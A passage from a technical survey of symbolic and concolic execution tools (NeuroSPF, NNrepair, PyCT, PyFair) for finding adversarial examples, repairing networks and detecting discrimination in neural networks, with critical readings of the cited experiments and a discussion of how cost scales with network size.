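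Besides the Java code, the translator writes out the weights, a description of the layers and a settings file. The user picks a solver and the allowed range of symbolic values in the settings file, then marks particular inputs or weights as symbolic in a short driver program.

SPF interprets every Java instruction in its own virtual machine. This lets it track symbolic values but slows all execution, including reading the weights from a file. Loading the weights involves no symbolic values, so NeuroSPF moves it into "peer classes", which run natively, outside SPF's interpreter.

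As a demonstration, Usman and colleagues took a random MNIST image of an 8, made the pixel at position (15, 15) symbolic, and added an assertion that fails if the label is anything but 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising this pixel from 0 to 218 changes the label to 9. This single example is little evidence of how often the method works.

They also measured how long it takes to label 100 images, in seconds:

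| Network | Keras | Java | SPF without peer classes | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lower accuracy | 0.1 | 0.2 | over 3,600 | 34.1 |
| MNIST, higher accuracy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2,424.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 4.2 | over 3,600 | 1,908.1 |

The peer classes made SPF 56 times faster on the one network where it finished without them. But NeuroSPF still took about 340 times as long as Keras on the first network and 19,000 times as long on the third.

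These times measure the overhead of running a network inside the engine, not the duration of a symbolic search, which depends on the number of symbolic variables, paths and constraints, as Usman and colleagues point out. The 54-second attack on the lower-accuracy MNIST network suggests that a search can take much longer, since one image with one symbolic pixel took more time than 100 images did in the timing test.

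Usman and colleagues expect that making every input symbolic will not scale. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022), Böing, Howar and colleagues tried this on two very small networks, which they also translated into ordinary code. The first had 19 ReLU units and so 524,288 conceivable activation patterns. Listing them all and then checking which were feasible had not finished after five days. Discarding infeasible paths after each layer cut the time to five hours, or 50 minutes with parallel processing. A network with 38 units took 15 hours even in parallel.

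### Repairing a network by making its weights symbolic

When the weights are symbolic and the inputs are fixed, the solver looks for changed weights instead of a changed image. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses NeuroSPF this way to correct networks without retraining them.

The example network can show how this works. It labels the adversarial example (0.9, 0.36) as B instead of A. Suppose the tool suspects the weight of 2 in score B and replaces it with 2 + δ, where δ is unknown. For this input, score A is 0.54 and ReLU(u2) is 0.26, so A wins if

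0.26·(2 + δ) + 0.05 < 0.54, which requires δ to be below about −0.115

A repair should also preserve correct behaviour. The input (0.3, 0.9) should keep its label B, which requires 0.2·(2 + δ) + 0.05 > 0, or δ > −2.25. A change of −0.12 meets this condition and corrects the faulty input. But the solver guarantees the right label only for the inputs it was given, and this change barely affects the inputs nearby. With x1 at 0.9, the network used to switch to B when x2 passed 0.35, and now it switches at about 0.36.

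The conditions are linear because NNrepair changes weights in only one layer. Every value computed before that layer is a known number, so no unknown multiplies another. The tool finds suspicious weights by comparing how much each connection contributes on misclassified and correctly classified inputs. It can repair the last layer, as in the example, or an earlier one.

When NNrepair repairs an earlier layer, tracing each change to the label could produce too many constraints. It therefore looks for an activation pattern in that layer that is typical of correctly classified images of a class, and changes the weights so that the misclassified images produce the same pattern. It computes a separate repair for each class and combines them, for example by voting.

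The largest gain was on an MNIST network with a backdoor that made it label any digit as 7 if the image had a white square in one corner. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on such images from 10.38% to 55.94% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.11 percentage points. On a CIFAR-10 network with a similar backdoor, the gain was 3.77 points. For images altered by the fast gradient sign method, the best gains were 10.40 points on MNIST and 0.34 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on normal images never rose by more than 0.20 points.

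These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever method of combining the repairs did best on the test images. Usman and colleagues note that a user would have to choose the method using separate data.

Generating the constraints in SPF took 15 to 60 minutes per class, while solving them with Z3 took less than a minute. Running the network inside the engine was therefore the slow part, even though all but a few of the network's values were concrete.

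### How PyCT pairs numbers with formulas

PyCT is a concolic testing tool for Python. The first version, from 2021, tested ordinary programs and accepted only integers and strings as inputs. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* extended it to neural networks in 2024. PyFair, which tests for discrimination, also builds on PyCT.

PyCT replaces each symbolic input with an object that holds both a number and a formula. If an input x has the value 1, then x + 1 becomes the pair (2, x + 1). Python lets the tool redefine operations such as addition and comparison for these objects, so addition updates both halves. At an if-statement, the program takes the branch determined by the number, and PyCT records the condition given by the formula. It also queues the branch not taken, together with the conditions that led to it.

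On the example network, starting from (0.9, 0.3) with x2 symbolic, the search goes like this:

1. The input x2 becomes the pair (0.3, x2). The two sums are then (0.6, 0.9 − x2) for u1 and (0.2, x2 − 0.1) for u2.
2. The ReLU code tests whether u1 is below 0. It isn't, so PyCT queues the alternative, 0.9 − x2 < 0.
3. The code tests u2 in the same way, and PyCT queues "0.9 − x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − 0.1 < 0".
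4. The network returns label A, which ends the first run.
5. PyCT takes the first formula from the queue. The solver might return x2 = 0.95. The network now scores 0 for A and 1.75 for B, so the label has changed and the search stops.

If PyCT had taken the second formula first, the solver might have returned 0.05. With that value, the label would have stayed A, and PyCT would have queued that run's untaken branches and continued.

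None of these formulas includes the scores. PyCT moves to a different path and only then checks whether the label has changed, whereas DeepCheck stays on the seed's path and searches for an input with a different label. All values of x2 between 0.35 and 0.9 change the label without leaving the seed's path, so DeepCheck searches for exactly these values and PyCT does not. But PyCT can reach faults on other patterns, which DeepCheck misses.

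### Extending PyCT to neural networks

Keras does arithmetic in optimised libraries that cannot handle values that pair a number with a formula. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* therefore rewrites each type of layer in plain Python, with loops in place of matrix multiplication. The rewrite covers convolutional layers and two kinds of recurrent network, the simple RNN and the more elaborate LSTM, which process a sequence step by step.

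Recurrent networks usually rely on the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid, which have no branches, so the rewritten code adds some. For tanh, it tests whether the sum is exactly 0, at least 3 or at most −3, but computes the same formula in every case. These branches exist only to give the solver conditions to negate, and crossing one may have little effect. In the paper's worked example, the first queued formula requires 1.028 + 0.1·x to equal 0. Its solution, x = −10.28, leaves the label unchanged.

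Both functions also contain exponentials, which PyCT cannot follow symbolically. When it reaches one, it records a last condition on the formula, drops the formula and continues with only the concrete number. DART did much the same with nonlinear arithmetic. *Concolic Testing with Profiler*, which also extends PyCT, gives the example of a password check that calls a hash function. After the hash, the tool no longer has a formula linking the result to the password, so it can't search for passwords that would send the program down another path.

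The main experiment used four small MNIST networks with between 678 and 3,050 parameters, and the first 100 test images. PyCT began by making one pixel symbolic, the one with the highest SHAP score, and retried each failed image with 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels. Each attempt could take half an hour on the convolutional networks and an hour on the recurrent ones. The table gives the cumulative share of images whose label changed:

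| Symbolic pixels | Convolutional, 678 parameters | Convolutional, 2,418 parameters | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| up to 4 | 10% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| up to 8 | 25% | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| up to 16 | 33% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| up to 32 | 53% | 73% | 62% | 60% |

One-pixel attacks almost never worked, although these networks are tiny. The choice of pixels mattered a great deal, and randomly chosen pixels gave final success rates of only 2% to 12%. The gap between random and deliberate choice is wide, even allowing for the fact that random choice is a weak baseline on MNIST, where many pixels lie in the empty margin.

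The search order also affected the results. The paper compares a queue, which takes the oldest formula first, with a stack, which takes the newest first and so starts with the deepest branches. On the recurrent networks, the stack's success rates were only 9% and 4%. On the smaller convolutional network, the stack reached 87%, against 53% for the queue. The paper recommends the stack for convolutional networks, but on the larger one it reached only 59%, against 73% for the queue. The stack was still improving when time ran out, so the recommendation rests on a guess about how it would perform in longer runs.

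Two other networks gave very different results. One was an LSTM that recommends buying, selling or waiting from 20 days of share prices. Changing a single price altered its recommendation in 83.5% of cases, but many of the new recommendations may be correct. The right answer is "sell" after three consecutive days of rising prices and "buy" after three days of falling prices, so changing one price can change the right answer.

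The other network was an LSTM with 53,301 parameters that classifies film reviews, and PyCT never changed its label. A single run of the network took about 15 minutes on average with one symbolic input, and no run finished within 12 hours with 100. Solving a formula took only about four seconds, so execution was again the bottleneck.

The paper also compares PyCT with DeepConcolic on 1,000 MNIST images. When allowed to alter up to 32 pixels, PyCT changed the label for 71.1% of images on the smaller convolutional network and 18% on the larger one. DeepConcolic changed the label for only 7.2% and 1.1%, although it could alter every pixel. DeepConcolic's successful attacks were much faster, taking 5 and 30 seconds on average, compared with 317 and 526 seconds for PyCT's successful 32-pixel attacks.

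The comparison favours PyCT in two ways. DeepConcolic had ten minutes per image, whereas PyCT had ten minutes for each of its five attempts. DeepConcolic was also searching for inputs that increase neuron coverage, not inputs that change the label. PyCT's formulas don't include the label either, but its search continues until the label changes.

### Attention and approximate formulas

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) extended PyCT to Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A Transformer splits its input into a sequence of positions. Its attention layers compute a score for every pair of positions, and a softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The output at each position is then a weighted average over all positions.

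Each attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Products of unknowns therefore appear, which never happened in a ReLU network on a fixed pattern. In a toy example from the paper, the input has two positions with the values 2 and 1, and the first becomes the unknown v. Leaving out a constant factor of 1/√2, the attention scores are:

| | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
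|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Row 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

The if-statements come from the softmax, which finds the largest score in each row and subtracts it from the others to avoid very large exponentials. At v = 2, the scores are 27 and 18 in the first row and 18 and 12 in the second, so the first entry is larger in both. PyCT queues the conditions under which the second entry would be larger, 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3 for the first row and 12 > 6v + 6 for the second. For the second condition, the solver might return v = −3, which changes the toy network's label from 9 to 8.

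Unlike with a ReLU, the network computes the same function on both sides of these branches, because subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. The branch taken still indicates which position receives the most weight.

PyCT then replaces the inputs of the exponentials with their current values. The attention weights become constants in all later formulas, which can make those formulas badly wrong. In the second row of the toy example, position 2 receives about 1.4% of the weight at v = 2 but nearly all of it at v = −3.

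A solution may therefore not follow the path that PyCT targeted, so Hong and colleagues run every candidate on the original network and count it only if the label changes. This rules out false alarms, but PyCT can still miss faults, and an unsolvable formula proves little if it depends on attention weights.

### One-value attacks on five networks

Hong and colleagues tested PyCT on five CIFAR-10 networks: three compact Transformers and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. They used the first 100 test images and allowed 900 seconds per attack. In what they call "one-pixel" attacks, PyCT changed only one colour value of one pixel, and SHAP scores determined which value.

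The baseline was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, and retains those that work best. It sees only the network's outputs. The two methods changed the label this often:

| Network | Parameters | Differential evolution | PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
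| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Total | | 75 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

PyCT succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and the reverse happened in only 11, a gap too large to be due to chance. The results for ResNet18 and VGG16 also show that such an engine can work on networks with millions of parameters, at least when only one input value is symbolic.

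Hong and colleagues counted any label change as a successful attack. They did not remove images that the network had already misclassified, so some of the changes may have corrected an error.

It is less clear whether symbolic execution explains the result. PyCT had access to the network's internals for its formulas and the SHAP scores, while differential evolution did not. Differential evolution also stopped improving well before the 900-second limit, probably because it ran out of queries or got stuck, so it might have found more if restarted. The study includes no gradient attack.

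Hong and colleagues tested whether choosing the right value to change was enough. On the two-layer Transformer, they assigned random numbers to the pixel that SHAP had selected, and the label changed in only 1% to 5% of 100 tests. They conclude that the solver matters more than the choice of pixel, but they don't say how many numbers they tried in each test. If they tried only one, they might have found many of the same faults by trying a few dozen per image.

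An even simpler check would have been to try all 256 levels of a colour value in an ordinary image and see whether any of them changes the label. Those 256 runs of the network should take seconds, whereas PyCT took between 272 and 500 seconds per image on average.

### What SHAP adds to the search order

The main new idea in the study is to use SHAP scores to order the queue as well as to choose the pixel. Before the search starts, PyCT estimates how strongly each unit influences the output. Every queued branch then receives a priority based on the influence s of the units it belongs to and the length L of its path:

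priority = (1 − α)·log10(|s| + ε) − α·log10(L + 1)

Here ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The setting α ranges from 0, where only influence counts, to 1, where only path length counts. Hong and colleagues chose 0.6. With that setting, a branch with influence 0.01 and path length 100 has a priority of about −2.0, so it goes ahead of a branch with influence 0.1 and path length 1,000, whose priority is about −2.2.

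For networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNet18, PyCT scores each inner unit by the derivative of the predicted label's score with respect to that unit, multiplied by the difference between the unit's current value and its average over a set of background images. This replaces the true SHAP score and is very close to DeepCheck's *coi* score, which multiplies a feature's coefficient by its value.

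Hong and colleagues tested the new priority on the two-layer Transformer, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, by changing only the order in which PyCT took formulas from the queue. PyCT changed the label for 56 of 100 images when it took the oldest formula first and for 60 with the new priority. The median time also fell from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds with the new priority, and the median path length fell from 746 to 285.

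Four extra successes are weak evidence. Even if the new order lost none of the original 56, chance alone would produce a gap this lopsided about one time in eight. The 2025 version of the study found a similarly small difference on a one-layer Transformer, with 67 successes against 65. The drop in median time is more impressive, but the results for other values of α suggest that SHAP had little to do with it:

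| Order | Successes | Median time (s) | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 56 | 467.7 | 746 |
| α = 0 (influence only) | 40 | 1,800.1 | 1,029 |
| α = 0.2 | 53 | 463.1 | 804 |
| α = 0.4 | 58 | 232.1 | 456 |
| α = 0.6 | 60 | 230.1 | 285 |
| α = 0.8 | 60 | 267.7 | 256 |
| α = 1 (path length only) | 60 | 238.5 | 258 |

Ranking by influence alone did much worse than the plain queue. Ranking by path length alone (α = 1) reached the same 60 successes as the chosen setting, α = 0.6, and its median time was only 8.4 seconds longer, so path length accounts for about 96% of the improvement over the plain queue. Adding some influence by lowering α from 1 to 0.8 slowed the search by more than those 8.4 seconds. Hong and colleagues also chose α = 0.6 using the same 100 images, which slightly favours that setting.

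They argue that balancing influence with path length gives the best results, and α = 0.6 also has the lowest mean time, at 799.4 seconds against 829.1 for path length alone. But they did not record how long the SHAP scores took to compute, so none of these times includes it. Path length alone needs no scores for the inner units, so counting that time could erase the small advantage of α = 0.6.

Ranking branches by path length helps because PyCT can solve the short formulas from every run first, and these are faster to solve. A plain queue works through every branch of the first run, including those with very long formulas, before it reaches any branch of the second.

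SHAP seems more useful for choosing which input to make symbolic. In the 2024 study, choosing the input this way raised success rates on the MNIST networks from 2–12% to 53–73%. Hong and colleagues used SHAP to choose the pixel in every ordering they compared, so their comparison doesn't measure this benefit.

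## How paired copies of a network expose discrimination

Individual discrimination occurs when changing only a protected attribute of an input, such as sex, race or age, changes the network's label. The original and changed inputs form a discriminatory pair. Discrimination is easier to judge than many apparent faults found by changing images, because the new label for a changed image may be correct. If a network approves one loan applicant and refuses another who differs only in sex, a tester can object without knowing which decision is right.

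Suppose the example network classifies loan applications, where x1 is a protected attribute recorded as 0 or 1, x2 is the applicant's debt on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, and label A means approval. If x1 is 0, both hidden units are inactive, A scores 0 and B scores 0.05, so the network rejects every application. If x1 is 1, both units are active, A scores 1 − x2 and B scores 2·x2 + 0.05, so the network approves any application with a debt below about 0.317. Every debt below that figure therefore gives a discriminatory pair.

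Group fairness, by contrast, compares how often whole groups get a favourable label. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this comparison can miss discrimination if a network favours a group in some situations and disfavours it in others. The individual definition ignores discrimination through related features, such as an occupation that mostly women hold.

### Symbolic execution on a stand-in

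Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, wanted a method that works on any model, even one whose code is unavailable. They therefore fit a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around one input and run symbolic execution on the tree:

1. Take an input from the training data.
2. Run the model on it with every combination of protected values. If the label changes, record a case.
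3. Build the tree with LIME, a tool that runs a model on many variations of an input and fits a simpler model to the results. The conditions on the input's route through the tree serve as the path condition, and each has a confidence score.
4. Negate one condition on an unprotected feature, solve for a new input, and return to step 2.

After finding a discriminatory case, a "directed" search negates a low-confidence condition and keeps all the others, so the new input is likely to behave like the old one. An "undirected" search looks for new behaviour by negating a high-confidence condition, keeping the conditions before it and dropping those after it, much as DART did.

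Agarwal and colleagues ran 12 tests on eight data sets, with up to 1,000 generated inputs per test. On average, 30.3% of the inputs revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% for THEMIS, a tool that picks inputs at random.

Very little of this success came from exploring paths. The directed search found 3,575 of the 3,638 cases, 59 came from the training data, and the undirected search found four. The undirected search had the lowest priority and generated only 150 inputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also tested it on four data sets with the directed search switched off. On German credit data, it found 18 cases among 999 inputs, while 1,000 inputs taken from the training data contained 70. On car rental data, the undirected search and the training data both had a success rate of 79%. On the other two data sets, the undirected search generated only 11 inputs and found no cases. Agarwal and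 colleagues conclude that training data is better for finding a first case.

The directed search was easy because all the tested models were logistic regressions, which compare one weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Changing a protected attribute from 0 to 1 shifts this sum by a fixed amount, so the discriminatory inputs form a band of constant width beside the threshold. A small change to an input in the band usually leaves it there, so the search mostly found variants of one fault. In a neural network, the width of the band can vary across the input space.

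Every case the method reports is genuine, because step 2 runs the real model. However, the tree's paths do not correspond to the model's own. An input that takes a new path through the tree may follow an old one through the model, and an unsolvable path condition proves nothing about the model. LIME may also produce different conditions for inputs that behave alike, which makes it hard to track what the search has explored.

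Xiao and colleagues ran the version of the method published as *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019) on six-layer neural networks for an hour at a time, and it found between 1,806 and 14,858 cases of discrimination in each of seven tests. It found none in a support vector machine trained on census data. They attribute such failures to the method's dependence on LIME, which constrains the search when its explanation is weak.

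### Building the paired network

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, which analyses the network itself. The simplest way to do this is to use PyCT unchanged. PyCT takes one person's data, makes the protected attribute symbolic, and searches for a value that changes the label.

This search is limited to the people it starts from. The example network refuses an applicant with a debt of 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, but that result doesn't show how it treats applicants with smaller debts. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls fairness around given inputs "local" and fairness over the whole input space "global".

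To search globally, PyFair joins two copies of the network. The copies share the unprotected features, but each has its own protected attributes. The paired network outputs 1 if the copies give different labels and 0 if they agree. For the example network, the inputs are x1, x2 and x1′, and the first hidden layer has these weights:

| Unit | x1 | x2 | x1′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
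| u2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| u1′ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| u2′ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In general, let P be the block of first-layer weights on the protected features, N the block on the unprotected ones, and W the weights of any later layer. With one row per unit, the paired network uses these matrices:

```
first layer:   [ P  N  0 ]      later layers:   [ W  0 ]
               [ 0  N  P ]                      [ 0  W ]
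```

Each bias appears twice, once per copy. The zeros are needed to keep the copies from influencing each other. The pseudocode in the 2025 version replaces them with further copies of W in the later layers, presumably by mistake.

The argument that the paired network captures discrimination exactly is short:

1. In the first layer, the zeros cut the first copy off from x1′ and the second copy off from x1. The first copy therefore computes what the original network computes for (x1, x2), and the second what it computes for (x1′, x2).
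2. ReLU acts on each unit separately, and the zeros in the later layers keep the copies apart, so the same is true of every later layer and of the final scores.
3. If the output is 1, the original network gives (x1, x2) and (x1′, x2) different labels. These inputs share their unprotected features. They must differ in a protected one, because a network always gives the same input the same label. They are therefore a discriminatory pair.
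4. Conversely, any discriminatory pair supplies values of x1, x2 and x1′ for which the output is 1.

A network is free of individual discrimination exactly when its paired version outputs 0 for every allowed input. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) had already used a solver on formulas for two copies of a network, though Huang and colleagues call the paired architecture their key innovation. PyFair adds a way to build the pair as a network that a concolic tool can run. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking this kind of fairness is, in general, as hard as checking whether a network's outputs stay within given bounds.

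### When an exhausted search is a proof

PyFair runs the paired network in PyCT. PyCT may empty its queue of untaken branches without finding a discriminatory pair. This shows that no such pair exists only if the final choice of label is itself one of the branches.

Suppose the search on the example network starts with protected attributes x1 = 1 and x1′ = 0 and a shared debt of x2 = 0.5. Whatever the debt, an applicant with x1 = 1 activates both hidden units and one with x1 = 0 activates neither, so the solver can reach every activation pattern while keeping the debt at 0.5. The network refuses both applicants each time, the queue empties, and the search misses every pair with a debt below 0.317.

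Suppose the comparison of the two scores is also an if-statement. The first run then records that A did not exceed B in the first copy, which means 1 − x2 ≤ 2·x2 + 0.05. Negating this condition requires a debt below 0.317, so the solver must return a discriminatory pair.

According to the revised version of the paper, a proof requires formulas that represent both the label decision and the allowed input values exactly, and a search that covers every path. If the solver fails to settle even one query, the proof fails.

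Most of PyFair's experiments don't meet the first requirement. The networks end in a sigmoid, which PyCT can't follow symbolically. After the first run, the queue is as long as the number of hidden units, which suggests that the label decision was not among the branches. This affected the result for a credit network called GC4, where PyFair worked through its whole queue, with 2,091 solver queries in 1,841 seconds, and found no discrimination. Huang and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) found 77 cases in that network with age as the protected attribute.

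### The comparison with Fairify

Huang and colleagues tested 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan had collected, with between 9 and 300 hidden units. Twelve predict income from US census data, eight predict whether a bank's clients will accept an offer, and five predict credit risk from German loan data. The overall results favour PyCT:

| Search | Protected attributes | Networks with a case |
|---|---|---|
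| PyCT, from single inputs | one | 23 of 25 |
| Fairify | one | 19 of 25 |
| PyFair, on the paired network | two or three | 15 of 17 |

Fairify divides the input space into regions and finds which hidden units can never activate within each region. It removes those units and gives the solver Z3 two copies of the smaller network. This lets Fairify prove that some regions contain no discrimination.

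The comparison is uneven, because Fairify had 1,800 seconds per network and PyCT had no such limit. On one bank network, PyCT took ten hours to find a case. Biswas and Rajan also gave Fairify a second try at the six networks it had missed, with an hour for each and smaller regions, and it found cases in three more. With similar time limits, the gap almost disappears:

| Time allowed per network | PyCT | Fairify |
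|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| 60 minutes | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

Even these figures favor PyCT, which split 1,500 random inputs among 30 parallel processes. If the time of every process counts, the 30 processes use up 1,800 seconds in one minute, and by then PyCT had found cases in only seven networks. Counting this way is somewhat unfair to PyCT, since six of those seven runs took between 33 and 34 seconds, which suggests a fixed start-up time. Fairify also did more work, because it continued after finding its first case and tried to settle as many regions as it could.

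The paired search needs only one starting input, and it found cases of discrimination in 13 networks within 30 minutes. Its task was easier in one respect, because it could change race, age and sex together in the census networks, and age and sex together in the credit networks. Even so, it was faster than PyCT's single-input search on only six of the 15 networks where both succeeded. On one credit network, the paired search took more than 11 hours, while PyCT's search, which changed only sex, took 34 seconds.

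Both searches failed on GC4 and on GC5, a credit network with 124 hidden units, although PyCT spent more than 14 hours on each. Kim and colleagues did find nine cases of discrimination in GC5, again with age as the protected attribute.

### What random sampling already finds

Huang and colleagues also estimated how common discrimination is in each network. They drew 100 people at random from the data, gave each a random new value of the protected attribute, counted how many labels changed, and repeated this 100 times. They used the estimate only to describe the networks, but it is also a baseline that needs no solver. The estimate is above zero for 19 of the 25 networks, so random sampling found discrimination in as many networks as Fairify did in 30 minutes.

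PyCT did better than sampling only on four bank networks, and even those results are puzzling. On one of them, PyCT found a case of discrimination after testing 13 inputs, while sampling found none in 10,000. PyCT may have drawn its inputs from a wider range than the data, or the solver may have chosen ages that sampling never tried. Either way, the pairs may not resemble real people.

Other tools have this problem too. Xiao and colleagues warn that test generators can produce impossible cases, such as a loan to a 10-year-old, and so give a wrong measure of how fair a model is in practice. Biswas and Rajan print one pair that describes an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week.

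### Networks retrained to reduce bias

A common remedy for discrimination is to find many cases of it, correct their labels, and retrain the network with them added to its data. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of this remedy on a census network, each with a tool that uses gradients to find the cases. The first tool, ADF, comes from *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020). The second, EIDIG, which Huang and colleagues applied with two settings, comes from *Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang.

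| Network | Sampled inputs showing discrimination | Time for PyFair to find a case |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | 8.5 hours |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | 6.8 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, first setting | 1.00% | 4.4 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, second setting | 1.24% | 6.1 hours |

Retraining made discrimination much rarer but did not remove it. At a rate of 1%, random sampling needs about 100 tries on average to find a case, which takes seconds, while PyFair needed more than four hours. These figures, from Huang and colleagues, are evidence against their view that constraint-based methods are often better than sampling at detecting subtle bias. They take support for that view from PyFair being faster on the retrained networks, but the differences between its times may be due to luck, since PyFair was run only once on each network.

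### Proving that a network is fair

In the last experiment, Huang and colleagues built five networks that cannot discriminate by age. They took the German credit networks and set every weight on the age input to zero. They also replaced the final sigmoid with a direct comparison against the threshold, which leaves the label unchanged and lets PyFair treat the decision as a branch.

PyFair proved two of the five networks fair within the limit of 1,800 seconds. The network with ten hidden units took 40 seconds and the one with nine took 1,798, so on a slightly slower computer PyFair would have proved only one. It ran out of time on the other three, which had 50, 100 and 124 hidden units. On the largest, the solver settled only three queries in half an hour.

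These properties were also unusually simple to prove. With no weight on age, the two copies always compute identical scores, which anyone can confirm by looking at the first layer's weights. A network that uses age but whose label never changes with it would be a more useful test, because inspecting the weights alone would not show whether age can change the label.

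## How the cost grows with network size

PyFair ran out of time on a network with 50 hidden units, yet PyCT changed labels in a network with 15 million parameters. These results are compatible because the work has several parts, and each grows with network size in its own way. Depending on its aim, a tool has to:

- carry formulas through the layers, which takes longer with every extra weight and symbolic input
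- solve the constraints of one activation pattern, with roughly one set of constraints per unit
- repeat this for every requirement of a coverage criterion
- rule out every activation pattern, if it is meant to prove something about the whole network

Two MNIST classifiers show how much these costs can differ. Both have 784 inputs, three hidden layers and 10 outputs. The small one has 10 units in each hidden layer, like the network in the DeepCheck papers, and the large one has 1,000.

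| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8,140 | 2,794,000 |
| Neuron coverage requirements | 30 | 3,000 |
| Sign-sign coverage requirements | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| Conceivable activation patterns | 2^30, about 10^9 | 2^3000, about 10^903 |

Making each hidden layer 100 times wider multiplies the number of neuron coverage requirements by 100 and the number of sign-sign requirements by 10,000. It also raises the number of conceivable activation patterns to the hundredth power.

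### Carrying formulas through the layers

An ordinary run multiplies each weight by one number. If t inputs are symbolic, each number becomes a linear formula with t coefficients and a constant, so the run needs up to t + 1 multiplications per weight. For the large network, that is about 5.6 million multiplications with one symbolic pixel and 2.2 billion with all 784, and compiled code can do either in seconds.

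This estimate assumes that the tool merges terms at every layer, as DeepCheck does with its lists of coefficients. Gopinath and colleagues also give a formula that computes each coefficient without merging terms. It multiplies the weights along every route from the input feature to the output, then adds up the products. The small network has 1,000 routes from each pixel to each output, and the large one has a billion. A tool that keeps its formulas written out in full could therefore become impractical on much smaller networks than one that merges terms.

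General engines also add a heavy overhead to every operation, as the slow runs of NeuroSPF and PyCT showed.

DeepConcolic's linear program avoids long formulas by giving each unit its own variable. The constraints then use the trained weights directly, and the solver combines them.

### Solving one activation pattern

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues timed this linear program on three MNIST networks, using the CPLEX solver on a laptop. They used each program to search for an input that would cover one pair of units under sign-sign coverage. The table gives the numbers of variables and constraints and the average time over 100 runs, with the hidden-layer widths in the column headings.

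| Hidden layers before the target unit | 78, 62, 73, 47 | 87, 33, 62 | 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 / 3,294 / 0.58 s | 873 / 3,312 / 0.57 s | 862 / 3,290 / 0.49 s |
| 2 | 926 / 3,418 / 0.84 s | 906 / 3,378 / 0.61 s | 917 / 3,400 / 0.71 s |
| 3 | 999 / 3,564 / 0.87 s | 968 / 3,502 / 0.86 s | 991 / 3,548 / 0.75 s |
| 4 | 1,046 / 3,658 / 0.91 s | | 1,089 / 3,744 / 0.82 s |
| 5 | | | 1,164 / 3,894 / 0.94 s |

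The last entry in each column is for a target in the output layer. If h is the number of units in the hidden layers before the target, two formulas reproduce every size in the table:

- variables = 784 + h + 2
- constraints = 4 × 784 + 2·h + 2

The two extra variables are presumably the target's sum and the distance d. The four constraints per pixel match the program described earlier, in which two keep the pixel within d of its old value and two keep it within its allowed range.

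Sun and colleagues conclude that the program is lightweight and that its complexity grows linearly with depth. This is true of the program's size, but there is little evidence that it is true of the time needed to solve it. The pixels account for 3,136 of the constraints, or more than 80% in every case, so the hidden layers add little to the program's size. In the five-layer network, the number of variables rises by 35% from the first row to the last, while the time rises by 92%. With so few measurements over such a narrow range, it is hard to tell whether the time grows linearly.

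For a target in the third hidden layer of the large network, the formulas give 2,786 variables and 7,138 constraints, about twice as many as in the largest program in the table. But the constraints would contain about 22 times as many weights, because each unit's sum has a term for every unit in the previous layer. The solving time would probably rise by much more than a factor of two, and the only theoretical guarantee is that it grows polynomially.

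Larger images also increase the cost. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 features, so the linear program needs about 602,000 constraints for the input alone. Sun and colleagues used their gradient search instead of linear programming when they tested VGG16 on ImageNet.

The problem is far smaller when most inputs are fixed at their seed values. With two symbolic pixels in the small network, DeepCheck's solver handles two unknowns and at most 30 inequalities from the hidden units, plus a few for the label and the pixels' limits.

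### Exact and floating-point solvers

CPLEX and most other linear programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. They therefore accept solutions that violate a constraint by less than a small tolerance. SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC5 handle linear constraints with exact fractions, which is usually slower, partly because the fractions can grow very long.

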